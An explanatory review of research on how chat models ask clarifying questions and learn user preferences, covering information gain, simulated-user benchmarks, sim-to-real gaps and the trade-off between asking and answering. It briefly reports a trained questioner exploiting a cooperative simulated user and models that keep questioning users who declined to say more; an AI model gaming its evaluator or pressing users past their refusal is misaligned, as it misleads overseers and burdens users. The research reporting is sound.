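# Why prompted chat models ask poor clarifying questions and learn a user's preferences slowly

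## Learning what a user wants by asking, and how it is tested

Preference elicitation means finding out what a particular user wants by asking questions or showing options. Designers of recommender systems have long studied it because a new customer has no history to learn from. Chat models face the same difficulty when the best answer to a request depends on who is asking. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two users who both ask an assistant for the best way to treat lower back pain. One is a physical therapist who wants anatomical detail and evidence-based treatment protocols, while the other is a patient with no medical background who wants simple steps in plain language. A reply that suits one serves the other poorly, and neither will mention their background unless the assistant asks.

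The assistant in such studies is usually a chat model (or instruction-tuned model), a language model that its developers trained further to follow requests and produce answers that people rate highly. A prompted model, also called "off the shelf" or "zero-shot", works from written instructions alone, with no training for the task at hand. Prompting is the natural first thing to try because it takes only one line of text to tell a chat model to ask about the user's preferences before it answers.

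A clarifying question is one that the assistant asks before answering, to obtain information that the request left out. Sometimes the missing information is a fact about the task. "Book me a hotel for Friday" plainly names no city, and the assistant can't book anything until the user supplies one. In other cases the missing information is a preference. An assistant can answer the question about back pain fully and correctly as it stands, but it has no information about how much detail, how many technical terms or how much reassurance the user prefers, and nothing in the wording shows that this is missing. Bose and colleagues treat the two as separate problems. The distinction matters for reading the evidence, because a model that reliably asks for missing facts may still never ask about preferences.

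A preference profile lists the attributes a user cares about, the value wanted on each, and how much each matters. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for learning what a user wants by asking, gives each attribute a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. A patient's profile might put 0.6 on plain language, 0.3 on reassurance and 0.1 on brevity. The profile leaves out attributes that don't matter to the user, which is most of them. In the data of Bose and colleagues, each task has 20 to 30 attributes on which people might differ, and the average user cares about two to four. Profiles also change with the occasion. A medical student may want precise terminology while revising for an exam but plain words during her own medical emergency.

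A reward function built from a user's profile scores any option or response by how well it suits that user. *PrefDisco* uses a weighted sum: a grader marks the response from 0 to 5 on each attribute, and the score is the sum of each mark times its attribute's weight. If a reply to the patient earns 5 for plain language, 2 for reassurance and 4 for brevity, its score is 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 4.0.

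The assistant first decides whether to ask a question or answer straight away. If it asks, it has to choose a question, and the reply should then change its belief, meaning the probabilities it assigns to the possible profiles or reward functions. After each turn, which is one question and one reply, it decides again whether to continue or stop. Once it stops, it has to write a response that uses what it learned. Engineers call this a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the profile is a hidden state, the questions are actions, and the replies are partial observations of the state. A failure at any step can spoil the outcome. For example, a model may ask an excellent question and then write the same answer it would have written without asking. You can't tell from the final score alone which step went wrong.

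### What one question is worth

Suppose three yes-or-no attributes of a user are unknown: whether they want technical terms, whether they want diagrams, and whether they want a short answer. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible profiles, which we assume are equally likely. Information theory measures this uncertainty in bits. Eight equally likely possibilities amount to 3 bits, four to 2 bits, two to 1 bit, and one to 0 bits.

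The expected information gain of a question is the uncertainty before asking minus the average uncertainty afterwards, with each possible reply counted according to its probability:

expected gain = H(now) − Σ P(reply) × H(after that reply)

H is uncertainty in bits. Half of the profiles imply a yes to "Do you want technical terms?" and half imply a no, so either answer leaves four profiles. H falls from 3 bits to 2, so the question yields 1 bit. Two more such questions, one for each remaining attribute, bring H to zero.

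An assistant could instead ask about a whole profile at once, such as whether the user wants exactly a short answer with technical terms and diagrams. A yes would identify the profile, but the chance of a yes is only one in eight. A no leaves seven profiles, or 2.81 bits of uncertainty. The average uncertainty after the question is therefore 7/8 × 2.81, or 2.46 bits, down from 3 bits, so the question yields about 0.54 bits. An assistant that keeps guessing profiles one by one needs between one and seven questions, since the seventh guess separates the last two candidates. The average is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 7) / 8, or about 4.4 questions, compared with three if it asks about one attribute at a time. The difference grows with the number of attributes. With ten yes-or-no attributes there are 1,024 profiles, and guessing profiles takes more than 500 questions on average, while asking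 about each attribute takes ten.

Some questions, such as "Would you like the answer to be accurate?", get the same reply under every profile, so they rule none of them out. Asking one may well make the model seem attentive, but it still uses up a turn.

When preferences are correlated, an answer about one also gives information about others. Bose and colleagues point out that users who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. If a taste for technical terms and a taste for diagrams agree in nine users out of ten, the reply about terms also cuts the uncertainty about diagrams from 1 bit to 0.47. How much a question reveals therefore depends on what the questioner knows about people in general. But even a full bit of information will hardly improve the final answer if it concerns an attribute with a weight of 0.05.

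### The usual test

Studies with real people are slow and expensive, so researchers generally use a second language model to simulate the user. This simulated user receives a hidden profile and answers the assistant's questions. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses three roles. GPT-4o plays a user with fixed hidden preferences. The assistant under test asks one question per turn and, after every reply, writes a complete answer outside the conversation. A judge, also GPT-4o, checks whether that answer satisfies every hidden preference. If it does, the conversation ends in success; if not, the assistant asks again, up to a limit of ten turns. The benchmark also includes the game Twenty Questions, with a limit of 20 turns, to test how well the assistant narrows down possibilities when no personal taste is involved.

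In one test conversation, a simulated traveller wants restaurant recommendations for Mumbai, and its only hidden preference is to avoid spicy food. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, then fine or casual dining, then dietary restrictions, and found the preference on the third turn. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, also began with cuisine, but then asked about the regions of India, the dishes of Maharashtra and the city's festivals, and reached diet only on the fifth turn. The traveller had nothing in its profile about these other topics, so it made up tastes as it went along, telling one assistant that it loved Italian and Chinese food and the other that it was curious about Maharashtrian cooking. A real concierge would have used those replies, but they didn't count in the test.

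Tsaknakis and colleagues report two measures. Success rate is the share of conversations in which the assistant's answer satisfies all the hidden preferences, so an answer that satisfies two out of three counts as a failure. Average stop turn is the average number of turns until success, where a failed conversation counts as the maximum number of turns. For example, if six conversations out of ten succeed on turn 4 and the other four reach the 10-turn limit without succeeding, the average stop turn is 6.4, although no conversation stopped near that turn.

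Other benchmarks give partial credit. They compare the assistant's final response with a generic response, which a model writes with no knowledge of the user, and with an oracle response, which it writes with the full profile in front of it. The judge scores all three, and the normalised score places the method between the other two:

100 × (method − generic) / (oracle − generic)

Suppose the generic response scores 3.0 out of 5, the oracle response 4.0, and the response after questioning 3.2. The normalised score is 100 × (3.2 − 3.0) / (4.0 − 3.0) = 20, which means the questions produced a fifth of the improvement that full knowledge of the user's preferences would have brought. If the response after questioning had scored 2.9, the normalised score would be −10, and the user would have been better off without the questions.

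The scale magnifies small differences when the generic and oracle responses score close together. With a gap of 0.2 instead of 1.0, the same loss of a tenth of a point would give a score of −50. The end points also differ between studies, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Li and colleagues measure each model against its own generic and oracle responses, so a model that makes poor use of a known profile has a low oracle score to match. Bose and colleagues pass every method's predicted profile to one fixed model, GPT-4.1, which writes all the final responses.

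Another measure, adaptivity, assesses the questions rather than the final answer. Bose and colleagues define it as how often two different answers to the same question lead to different next questions. If an assistant asks the therapist and the patient about their medical background, gets opposite answers and then asks both the same second question, it shows no adaptivity in that case. A fixed questionnaire always scores zero. But a high score doesn't by itself show that an assistant is using the answers, because one that ignored them and picked its second question at random from 14 remaining attributes would ask two users different questions 93% of the time.

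All three groups use a passive user, who answers what the assistant asks and volunteers nothing more. This lets them measure the assistant's skill at asking separately from the user's willingness to talk, since a more forthcoming user can change the result. It also prevents a problem found by Bose and colleagues, whose trained questioner learned to exploit a cooperative simulated user.

### How far a simulated user can stand in for a person

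Several groups have compared simulated users with real ones and found large differences. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a service agent handles airline and retail requests. They ran 31 simulated customers through the same tasks with the same agent. People wrote short turns 29.0% of the time, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o, and polite turns 15.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for GPT-4o. Real customers tended to say they needed help with a return, while simulated ones often opened with a full name, an email address and an order number. The best simulator scored 76.0 on an index from 0 to 100 that averages four kinds of behaviour with task outcomes and ratings, while people compared with other people scored 92.7.

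This cooperation makes the agent look better, with a success rate of 63.6% with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Zhou and colleagues tried to fix this with a prompt that describes how real customers behave, which they tested on 50 tasks with GPT-5-mini. Some features moved towards the human values, but the overall index got worse, falling from 70.9 to 64.6.

Simulated users can make an agent look better or worse than it is with people, so results cannot be corrected by a fixed amount. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria work through 18 retail tasks from τ-bench with a GPT-4o agent. On moderately difficult tasks, the agent succeeded 60% of the time in simulation but 39.0% with American participants. On the hardest tasks, it succeeded 0% of the time in simulation and 30.8% with American participants.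 Part of the second difference comes from the study's design, which grouped tasks by their success in simulation, so tasks that scored zero there could not score lower with people. The average gap between people and simulation was 15.1 percentage points, with a gap of 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Results also varied with the choice of simulator. Across the full set of retail tasks, replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated customer raised the same agent's success from 67.0% to 75.9%.

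A more ambitious remedy is to train a model to play the user. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flipping the Dialogue* that chat models simulate users poorly because they have been trained to be good assistants. In one experiment, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. To stay in role, the simulated user should not supply one. GPT-4o did so about 61% of the time. The researchers then trained UserLM-8b to produce the human side of some 344,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between people and ChatGPT. UserLM-8b supplied an answer only 6% of the time. When it replaced GPT-4o as the user in 65 mathematics and programming tasks, the GPT-4o assistant's score fell from 74.6% to 57.4%.

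Naous and colleagues take the lower figure as the more realistic one. They may be right, but they did not run those 65 tasks with people, and UserLM-8b differs from GPT-4o in ways that could hurt an assistant's performance for reasons other than realism. It conveyed about 76% of the information in the task, against 85% for GPT-4o, and was far more likely to add demands that were not in the task. Zhou and colleagues included the same model among their 31 and gave it only 62.0 on their index. As a customer, it gave nearly twice as many identifiers per turn as people did, and it sometimes introduced itself as the service agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute its failings to a limited ability to follow a complicated role.

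There is better evidence for trained simulators in open-ended conversation. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning, rewarding conversations that a judge scored highly and varying only the simulated user each copy practised with. In a study with 283 participants, the assistant that had practised with a prompted role-player won 51% of comparisons against the untrained original, no better than chance. The one that had practised with a simulator trained on WildChat won 58%. In a separate evaluation on real user requests, using a larger model as the role-player brought no improvement, while using a larger trained simulator did. These results may not conflict with those of Zhou and colleagues, since WildChat is much closer to open-ended chat than to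 a customer following a script. Unfortunately, tests of preference elicitation need a simulated user that both talks like a person and sticks exactly to a hidden profile.

The most favourable findings on simulated users concern how well they rank assistants. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine assistants on mathematics problems or documents, and rated them. Ratings from a simulator with a plain prompt had a rank correlation with the human ratings of 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents. Adding a description of the particular user's knowledge, preferences and writing habits raised these to 0.77 and 0.70, at less than 3% of the cost of the human study. A simulator with such a description is therefore a fairly good guide to which assistant is better, even where its absolute scores are off. However, the descriptions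 came from the real conversations that the simulator was to imitate, and a developer testing a new product has no such transcripts. People also often disagreed with each other. Among pairs of people who worked on the same document topic with the same assistant, 78.5% rated its conduct differently.

The judge may also be unreliable. When Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate conversations that people had also rated, it overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale, but was slightly stricter than people about whether the task had succeeded. Normalising the score cancels uniform leniency, because the judge also marks the generic and oracle responses, but it doesn't cancel a bias towards a particular style.

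It is not entirely clear how much of this applies to preference elicitation. τ-bench tasks depend on facts such as an order number, and its human participants were acting out written instructions rather than expressing their own wants. The passive user's instructions also forbid the most damaging habit, which is revealing everything at the start. Simulators seem to follow such instructions fairly well. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) includes an audit of 667 simulated answers to each of two trained assistants. The simulated users volunteered only 1% to 3% of the hidden details they revealed. They followed the rule to give one detail at a time less reliably, and 31% of the answers to one assistant contained two or more. An audit like this checks whether the simulator obeys its rules and doesn't show whether people behave that way.

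A passive simulated user still has a finished profile to consult, which a real person may not. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites work in which simulated participants answer more accurately than people, and simulated searchers and pupils show a "curse of knowledge", behaving as though they already knew what they were supposed to be finding out. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that real users' preferences are noisy, inconsistent and can change, and that they did not test for any of this in their evaluation. Someone who has never thought about how technical an explanation should be cannot report a preference when asked, and may answer differently after seeing a draft.

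*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) is the most relevant comparison. It repeated with real people an experiment in which algorithms infer a user's writing preferences. GPT-4o had played the users in the original, and the two sets of results differed widely. One reason was satisficing, which means settling for what is good enough. A simulated user compares each draft with its profile, while a busy person accepts a passable one. An algorithm that treats acceptance as approval then learns a preference the person doesn't have.

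## Deciding whether to ask or answer

An assistant should ask a question when the expected improvement in its answer outweighs the inconvenience of an extra turn. Suppose that 70% of the people who send a certain request want answer A and 30% want answer B, and that the right answer is worth 1 to the user and the wrong one nothing. An assistant that answers at once will give A, which has an expected value of 0.7. A question that reveals which answer the user wants raises this to 1, so it is worth asking if the inconvenience of the extra turn is less than 0.3 on the same scale. If 95% want A and 5% want B, answering at once has an expected value of 0.95, and the same question adds only 0.05.

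Asking improves the result only if the reply can change the answer. People sometimes misread a question or don't know their own taste, so suppose that replies are right only 65% of the time. A reply of "B" then raises the probability of B from 30% to 44%. A is still more likely, so the assistant should give A whatever the user replies, and asking doesn't help even though the reply carries some information. Replies are worth following only if they are right more than 70% of the time. At 80%, following them gives an expected score of 0.8, which is 0.1 more than always giving A, so the question is worth asking only if the penalty for an extra turn is less than 0.1.

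An assistant can also answer first and let the user object. A question takes up every user's time, while a wrong first answer affects only the 30% who wanted B. If a correction always fixes the answer, asking first is better only when reading the wrong answer and objecting to it takes the user more than 3.3 times as much effort as replying to a question. A long report easily meets this threshold, but a two-line reply rarely does.

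A prompted model doesn't receive any of these numbers. It has to estimate how much users differ, and how much the difference matters to them, from the request and general knowledge about people.

### Prompted models on *PrefDisco*

*PrefDisco*, which Li and colleagues published at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, is the most direct test of how models decide whether to ask about a user's preferences or answer. It uses 100 problems from each of ten existing benchmarks, which range from competition mathematics and logic puzzles to medicine and everyday social situations. Each problem is paired with ten of 100 invented users, for a total of 10,000 scenarios. The study tested 21 models, seven each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All date from 2025 or earlier, and the newest include o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

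Besides its generic and oracle responses, each model wrote a response after a conversation of up to five turns. The conversation prompt told the model to find out the user's preferences before answering, but the models asked an average of only 1.42 or 1.48 questions (the paper gives both figures).

In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and task, or 29%, the response after questioning suited the user less well than the generic one. Sixteen of these losses were under five points on the normalised scale and could be noise, but o3 lost 50 points on the logic puzzles of LogiQA, and o3-mini lost 48 on the factual questions of SimpleQA. The mean of all 210 scores was about 7, where 100 would match the oracle response. Newer models were not reliably better. Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of the oldest and cheapest models, improved on its generic response in all ten tasks and had the highest average score,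 about 23. OpenAI's o3-mini fell below its generic response in nine tasks.

One of the published dialogues shows how asking can make an answer worse. The user, a 70-year-old flower arranger from Hanoi, needs help with a problem about the percentage of girls at a school party. Her profile calls for pictures, gardening analogies and patient, very detailed explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked whether she wanted a step-by-step solution or guidance on how to approach the problem, and she chose step by step. It then asked whether it had read the percentages in the problem correctly. Its final solution was correct but shorter than the generic one, which had ended by verifying the result. The judge gave it 3 for depth of explanation, compared with 5 for the generic solution, and the overall score fell from 2.82 to 2.56. The generic solution was already step by step, so the one preference the model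 discovered could not have improved the answer.

The flower arranger's profile contains 23 attributes, and none has a weight above 0.054. Five questions that each settled one attribute would cover at most 27% of the total weight. Some attributes overlap, such as a visual learning style and a preferred format, so a good question could settle two or three at once. Still, no assistant could have come close to the oracle response for this user in five turns without a lot of inference. If many profiles are this long, the low scores partly reflect the design of the benchmark. A few good questions are far more valuable with the much shorter profiles of Bose and colleagues.

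### Whether too few questions explain the scores

Li and colleagues attribute many of the failures to asking too few questions. The number of questions correlated with alignment, their term for how well the response suits the profile, at r = 0.445, which means it accounts for about a fifth of the variation in alignment. The slope differed between model families, at 0.474 for Gemini, 0.379 for OpenAI's models and 0.117 for Claude. They interpret the steeper slope as a sign that Gemini models ask better questions. That is possible, but the Claude slope would also be shallow if Claude models asked equally good questions and made less use of the replies.

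A correlation can't show whether models that stop early would do better if they asked more questions, so Li and colleagues forced models to ask exactly 2, 4 or 8. Longer conversations improved alignment on CommonsenseQA and SocialIQA, which test everyday and social reasoning. On MATH, which tests mathematics, and MascQA, which tests materials science, alignment got worse as the number of questions rose. Stopping too early therefore can't explain the poor results on those two benchmarks, and a model that stopped after one question may have served its user better than if it had continued.

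They attribute the lower accuracy in mathematics and science to models' difficulty in reasoning formally while also adapting to a person. They conjecture that reinforcement learning on mathematical problems, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, has made models rely on a narrow set of solution methods. If a user needs an explanation without calculus, the model would then have to use a method it has been trained on less. The accuracy figures give this some support. Models solved 65.2% of problems in the generic condition, 61.8% with the full profile and 60.1% after asking questions. About two-thirds of the fall therefore occurred without any conversation, because the model had to satisfy a profile. Accuracy fell by 12.1% on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, but rose by 5.4% on CommonsenseQA.

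The alignment scores fit the conjecture less well. AIME's average across the 21 models is 11.9, the highest of the ten tasks and slightly above SocialIQA's 10.1, while the easier problems of MATH average 1.9. If mathematics made it hard to adapt to a user, AIME's alignment scores should be low, like its accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini also fits the conjecture poorly. It is a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning, like o3-mini, yet it beat its generic response on all ten tasks. No experiment in the paper varied how a model was trained.

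The forced runs also don't show whether the models asked the wrong questions or misused the replies, because they fix the number of questions but not their content. Eight questions like the one about the school party's percentages would teach a model nothing about its user and give it more chances to make mistakes. The oracle condition suggests that the models can adapt a mathematical explanation when they know what the user wants, since the normalised scale only makes sense if the oracle response is better than the generic one. The conversation therefore seems to cause the alignment losses, but only part of the loss in accuracy.

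The hidden profiles may also not contain the right attributes. A language model decided which attributes were relevant to each problem, and Li and colleagues checked its choices with three graduate students, who each gave 400 yes-or-no labels on 20 scenarios. The students agreed with one another moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.463, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper also reports that the annotators' average accuracy against their own majority vote was 61.5%. That can't be right, because at least two of three people are always in the majority, which makes the lowest possible average 66.7%. The figure may instead describe the language model's choices. If so, they matched human judgement only somewhat better than chance, which would be 50% because half the attributes shown were supposed to be relevant. An assistant could then get little credit for asking about things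 most people would consider relevant.

### Newer tests, with errors in both directions

Later benchmarks score the decision to ask or answer, and some of the models they test ask too much. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests ten models on 6,120 short dialogues that open with an ambiguous request. After the first clarifying question, a simulated user replies in one of six ways. If the user gives a precise reply or refuses to say more, the assistant should answer. If the reply is vague, off-topic, contradictory or factually wrong, the assistant should ask again.

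Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, made the right decision with 96.6% of precise users but only 36.5% of vague ones, because it tended to answer even when the user's reply had settled little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to ask too often. It was right with 94.8% of vague users but only 36.8% of precise ones, so it asked another question of almost two-thirds of the people who had just given it the information it needed. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked again 85.5% of the time when the user had declined to elaborate. Luo and colleagues conclude that the models are consistently biased towards answering too early, but this describes the Qwen models far better than Claude or Gemini. An assistant that always asked again would be right for four of the six kinds of user, or 66.7% of the time, which is better than both o3 and Qwen-2.5-7B. The best of the ten models, Llama-3.1-70B, averaged only 77.1%.

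Luo and colleagues also report that models make worse decisions as a dialogue goes on. GPT-4.1's score, for example, falls from 77.7% at the first turn to 56.9% at the second. This decline probably comes from the scoring. For all ten models, the second-turn score is within one percentage point of the first-turn score multiplied by the model's average across the six kinds of user. You would expect this if a dialogue counted as correct only when every decision so far had been right. Such a score falls with length even if a model decides equally well each time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 75.1% of its first decisions right and averaged 74.8% after the user's reply, but its reported second-turn score is 56.3%.

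When the goal of a user's opening request was unclear, as in "Help me write a report", the models asked a question 73% to 100% of the time. When only the scope was unclear, as in "Tell me about quantum computing", Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 27.1% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 16.5%. A model can't start a report without a topic, but it can write an overview of quantum computing without knowing what scope the user wants. Most preferences are like scope, because the request looks complete without them. The benchmark counts every immediate answer to a request with unclear scope as an error, which is too strict, since a general overview might suit most people who ask.

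Models released in 2026 still rarely ask questions when their instructions don't mention asking. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents DiscoBench, a set of 211 research questions, mainly in Chinese, for agents that search the web. The researchers rewrote the questions to contain 463 ambiguities, such as a description that fits several films, and let the agent ask a simulated user for a clue. Eleven models asked between 0.07 questions per task (Qwen3.6-Max) and 0.84 (ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro). Claude Opus 4.7 asked 0.58 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.81. The average task contained 2.2 ambiguities, although an agent that went wrong early would never have reached the later ones.

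Agents that searched and then asked got past an ambiguous step 93.4% of the time, compared with 56.5% for those that guessed at once. Those that kept searching and then guessed did worst, at 51.9%. Tao and colleagues point out that repeated searching often means the agent has already found several candidates, so it has noticed the ambiguity and still hasn't asked. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of asking, because the agents chose when to ask and the simulated user always had a clue written to resolve the difficulty. Still, ambiguity clearly made the questions much harder, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 40.8% to 81.0% when Tao and colleagues removed it.

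Across the ten models with valid results, a prompt that warned of possible ambiguity raised the average number of questions per task from 0.55 to 1.05, but raised accuracy only from 28.6% to 33.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 asked almost twice as often with the warning, yet its accuracy fell slightly, from 39.8% to 38.9%. A model that rarely asks can still ask well. Qwen3.6-Max hardly ever asked without the warning, but 94.7% of the questions it did ask were accurate. All of these ambiguities concern facts, and Tao and colleagues leave personal preferences to future work.

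The newest models have the opposite problem on formal puzzles about preferences. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 4,320 problems about allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching pairs. For example, a group may be choosing an apartment when the assistant doesn't know how one member ranks two of the options. If the same apartment is best under either ranking, the assistant should choose it without asking. If no apartment is acceptable under both, it should ask. If no apartment meets the budget and the commuting limit, knowing more about preferences won't help, and the assistant should propose the smallest permitted change to the requirements. The problems come in pairs that differ in whether a question or a change is necessary, and an exact solver computes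 the right decision, so no language model is needed to judge the answers.

GPT-6 Astra decided correctly in 92.6% of the problems. Of its 321 errors, 303 came in problems where it should simply have acted, so it erred in about 14% of those problems and in fewer than 1% of the problems that required a question or a change. Claude Sonnet 5 made 551 errors, 468 of them in problems where it should have acted, and its corresponding error rates were about 22% and 4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also intervened needlessly in many problems where the group's objective was uncertain but every possible objective led to the same choice.

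Changing the instructions removed some of this excess. On a subset of 2,160 problems, Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy rose from 85.7% to 90.6% when the prompt spelled out what each kind of response had to contain, and to 94.2% when the model also had to write down its evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.6% and then to 97.6%. Writing down the best action for each preference makes the model compare those actions, which it needs to do to decide whether to ask. Without such an instruction, it seems to treat any unknown as a reason to ask.

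Li, Lin and colleagues use a stricter criterion than expected benefit, requiring an action to be acceptable under every possible preference, however unlikely. An assistant that knows that 95% of users want A and 5% want B must therefore ask, even if the drawback of an extra turn outweighs the expected gain of 0.05. Their prompts also list asking among the permitted responses, whereas a person writing to a chatbot provides no such list. The results show that the newest models can overreact to missing information in a puzzle, but not how often those models would question an ordinary user.

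So the same model can ask too little in one setting and too much in another. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked less than one question per task on DiscoBench but intervened too readily on the formal puzzles. Models seem to ask too little when they can answer the request as it stands and nothing prompts them to ask, and too much when the instructions offer questions as an option or a round of clarification has already begun. Training on ratings of single replies, a common explanation for under-asking, doesn't explain why a model keeps questioning a user who has already answered. The best evidence on personal preferences is still *PrefDisco*, where models from 2025 and earlier asked few questions even when instructed to.

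### What a question costs, and to whom

Expected benefit is an average over users, so an assistant that maximises it can neglect people with unusual tastes. Park, Donahue and Raghavan, in *When to Ask a Question*, a paper for the 2026 Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing, work out when this happens in a simple mathematical model. Each user has n yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two groups. One group tends towards "yes" on every item and the other towards "no", but each individual preference departs from the group's tendency with probability p. A question reveals one preference, and the assistant guesses the rest. The user's score is

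score = n − questions asked − wrong guesses

which means that answering a question costs the user as much as one wrong guess.

With ten preferences, two groups of equal size and p = 0.1, an assistant that asks nothing guesses at random and gets half the items wrong, for a score of 5. If it asks about one item, each of the other nine has the same value with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. It then expects 9 × 0.18 = 1.62 wrong guesses, and the score rises to 10 − 1 − 1.62 = 7.38. A second question reduces the score to 6.56, because it subtracts a whole point for an answer that the assistant would probably have guessed correctly. One question is therefore best. If p is above one-third, members of the same group differ so much that even one question lowers the score.

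The result changes when one group contains 90% of users. The assistant can guess the majority's preferences without asking, which gives an average score of 8.2. Asking one question would lower this to 7.38, so it should answer at once. But the average score is 9 within the majority and 1 within the minority. The same problem occurs in the 95-to-5 example, where an assistant that always gives A never satisfies the 5% who want B.

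Park and colleagues therefore consider objectives that give extra weight to users with low scores. Moderate extra weight can justify more questions, because the replies help the assistant recognise members of the minority. But in their model, the best number of questions eventually falls as the weight increases, and it reaches zero when the objective counts only the worst-off users. This is because some people differ from their group on so many items that a few replies mislead the assistant about the rest, and these users also have the burden of answering.

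They also tried the idea on a dataset of real preferences, in which 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. They counted each person's top two as liked and the other eight as not liked, and penalized each question as much as 0.3 wrong guesses. The average score was highest with four questions, and asking fewer than three was no better than asking none. If chat users resemble the people in this dataset, a model that stops after one or two questions may take up their time without learning enough to help them. When they gave strong weight to users with low scores, the best number of questions rose to nine, and with still stronger weight it rose to all ten.

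Asking about all ten items gives every user a score of 10 − 10 × 0.3 = 7, but an assistant could score higher by asking nothing and guessing that the user liked none of them. That guess would be wrong about two items for every user, so everyone would score 8. Park and colleagues don't consider this strategy in the experiment, where the assistant always fills in the most likely values. The strategy would be useless for choosing a meal, and it scores well only because a correctly predicted dislike counts as much as a correctly predicted favourite. A weighted profile like those in *PrefDisco* would reduce this problem by giving most of the credit for the items the user cares about.

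Park and colleagues acknowledge that they treat questions as equally burdensome for every user and assume that the assistant knows exactly how preferences vary across the population. A chat model has to estimate both the burden and the variation. Users sometimes make the burden easy to estimate. In ClarifyMT-Bench, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash usually kept questioning the refusing users after they had made it clear that they didn't want another question.

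## Choosing what to ask

A clarifying question is useful if the user can answer it and the answer would change the response. Questions fail to meet these conditions in several ways, most of which are easy to spot in a transcript.

Some questions are too generic, such as "What are you looking for?", which asks users to repeat a request they have already described as well as they could. When Claude 3.5 Haiku asked the simulated traveller in the Mumbai test what type of dining experience they wanted, the traveller asked for a variety, from casual to fine dining. A reply like "a mix" or "a bit of everything" often means that the question was too generic and that the next draft of the answer will be much like the last.

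A model can also ask narrow questions too early. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct asked the same traveller which regions of India interested them before asking about diet. In a transcript, this problem appears as a series of questions that each follow up on a detail from the previous reply, while whole subjects go unmentioned.

Redundant questions ask for something the user has already said. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) describes a user who wanted an ensemble film from the 1970s or 1980s with a strong adult female lead. GPT-5.2 asked how strict the requirement for a female lead was, whether the user really wanted comedy, and whether "mystery/thriller" was essential or just a strong preference. Such questions have some value because a profile includes how much each attribute matters, but GPT-5.2 asked them over successive turns when it could have been searching for films.

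An assistant can also ask about something the user doesn't care about. In one summarising task from Tsaknakis and colleagues, a simulated reader wants a summary of a news story about an injured dog to focus on her medical treatment, the fundraising for her care and a similar case in Florida. The assistant asked whether the medical details should have a clinical or a narrative tone. The simulated reader chose a clinical tone, which wasn't in its profile, but a real reader might have said that they didn't mind.

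Finally, the user may be unable to answer. Saracay and colleagues give the example of someone buying hiking boots for the first time, who has never heard of lug depth (the depth of the tread on the sole) and so can't say how much they want. They may ask what the term means, tell the assistant to decide, or guess. A guess is hardest to detect because it looks like an ordinary answer. An experienced hiker could answer the same question at once, so an assistant can't judge a question without some idea of who will answer it.

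### Finding hidden preferences in conversation

Tsaknakis and colleagues tested four small or mid-sized models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used 20 Questions and two tasks that involve personal preferences, and ran every test three times. In personalised question answering, simulated users with one to three hidden preferences ask for advice on five topics, with ten users per topic. In personalised summarisation, the assistant summarises 15 each of news stories, encyclopedia articles, physics papers and patents for readers with two or three hidden preferences.

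The reported success rates range from 32% to 98%. These figures match the four-model averages in the hardest question-answering setting (shopping advice with three preferences) and the easiest (medical advice with one). The table shows these averages for every topic, with the average stop turn in brackets.

| Topic | One preference | Two preferences | Three preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 98% (2.1) | 97% (2.9) | 91% (3.9) |
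| Personal finance | 83% (4.2) | 76% (5.7) | 81% (5.6) |
| Pet ownership | 86% (4.1) | 76% (5.8) | 69% (5.4) |
| Restaurants for travellers | 83% (3.9) | 44% (7.1) | 39% (7.6) |
| Shopping | 62% (6.1) | 42% (7.9) | 32% (8.4) |

The topic affects success more than the number of preferences does. Average success across all topics fell from 82% with one preference to 62% with three, but the models did better with three medical preferences than with one shopping preference. Success varied more widely between individual models. With three restaurant preferences, Claude 3.5 Haiku succeeded 67% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 20%. Summarisation results varied less, averaging 77% success with two preferences and 70% with three.

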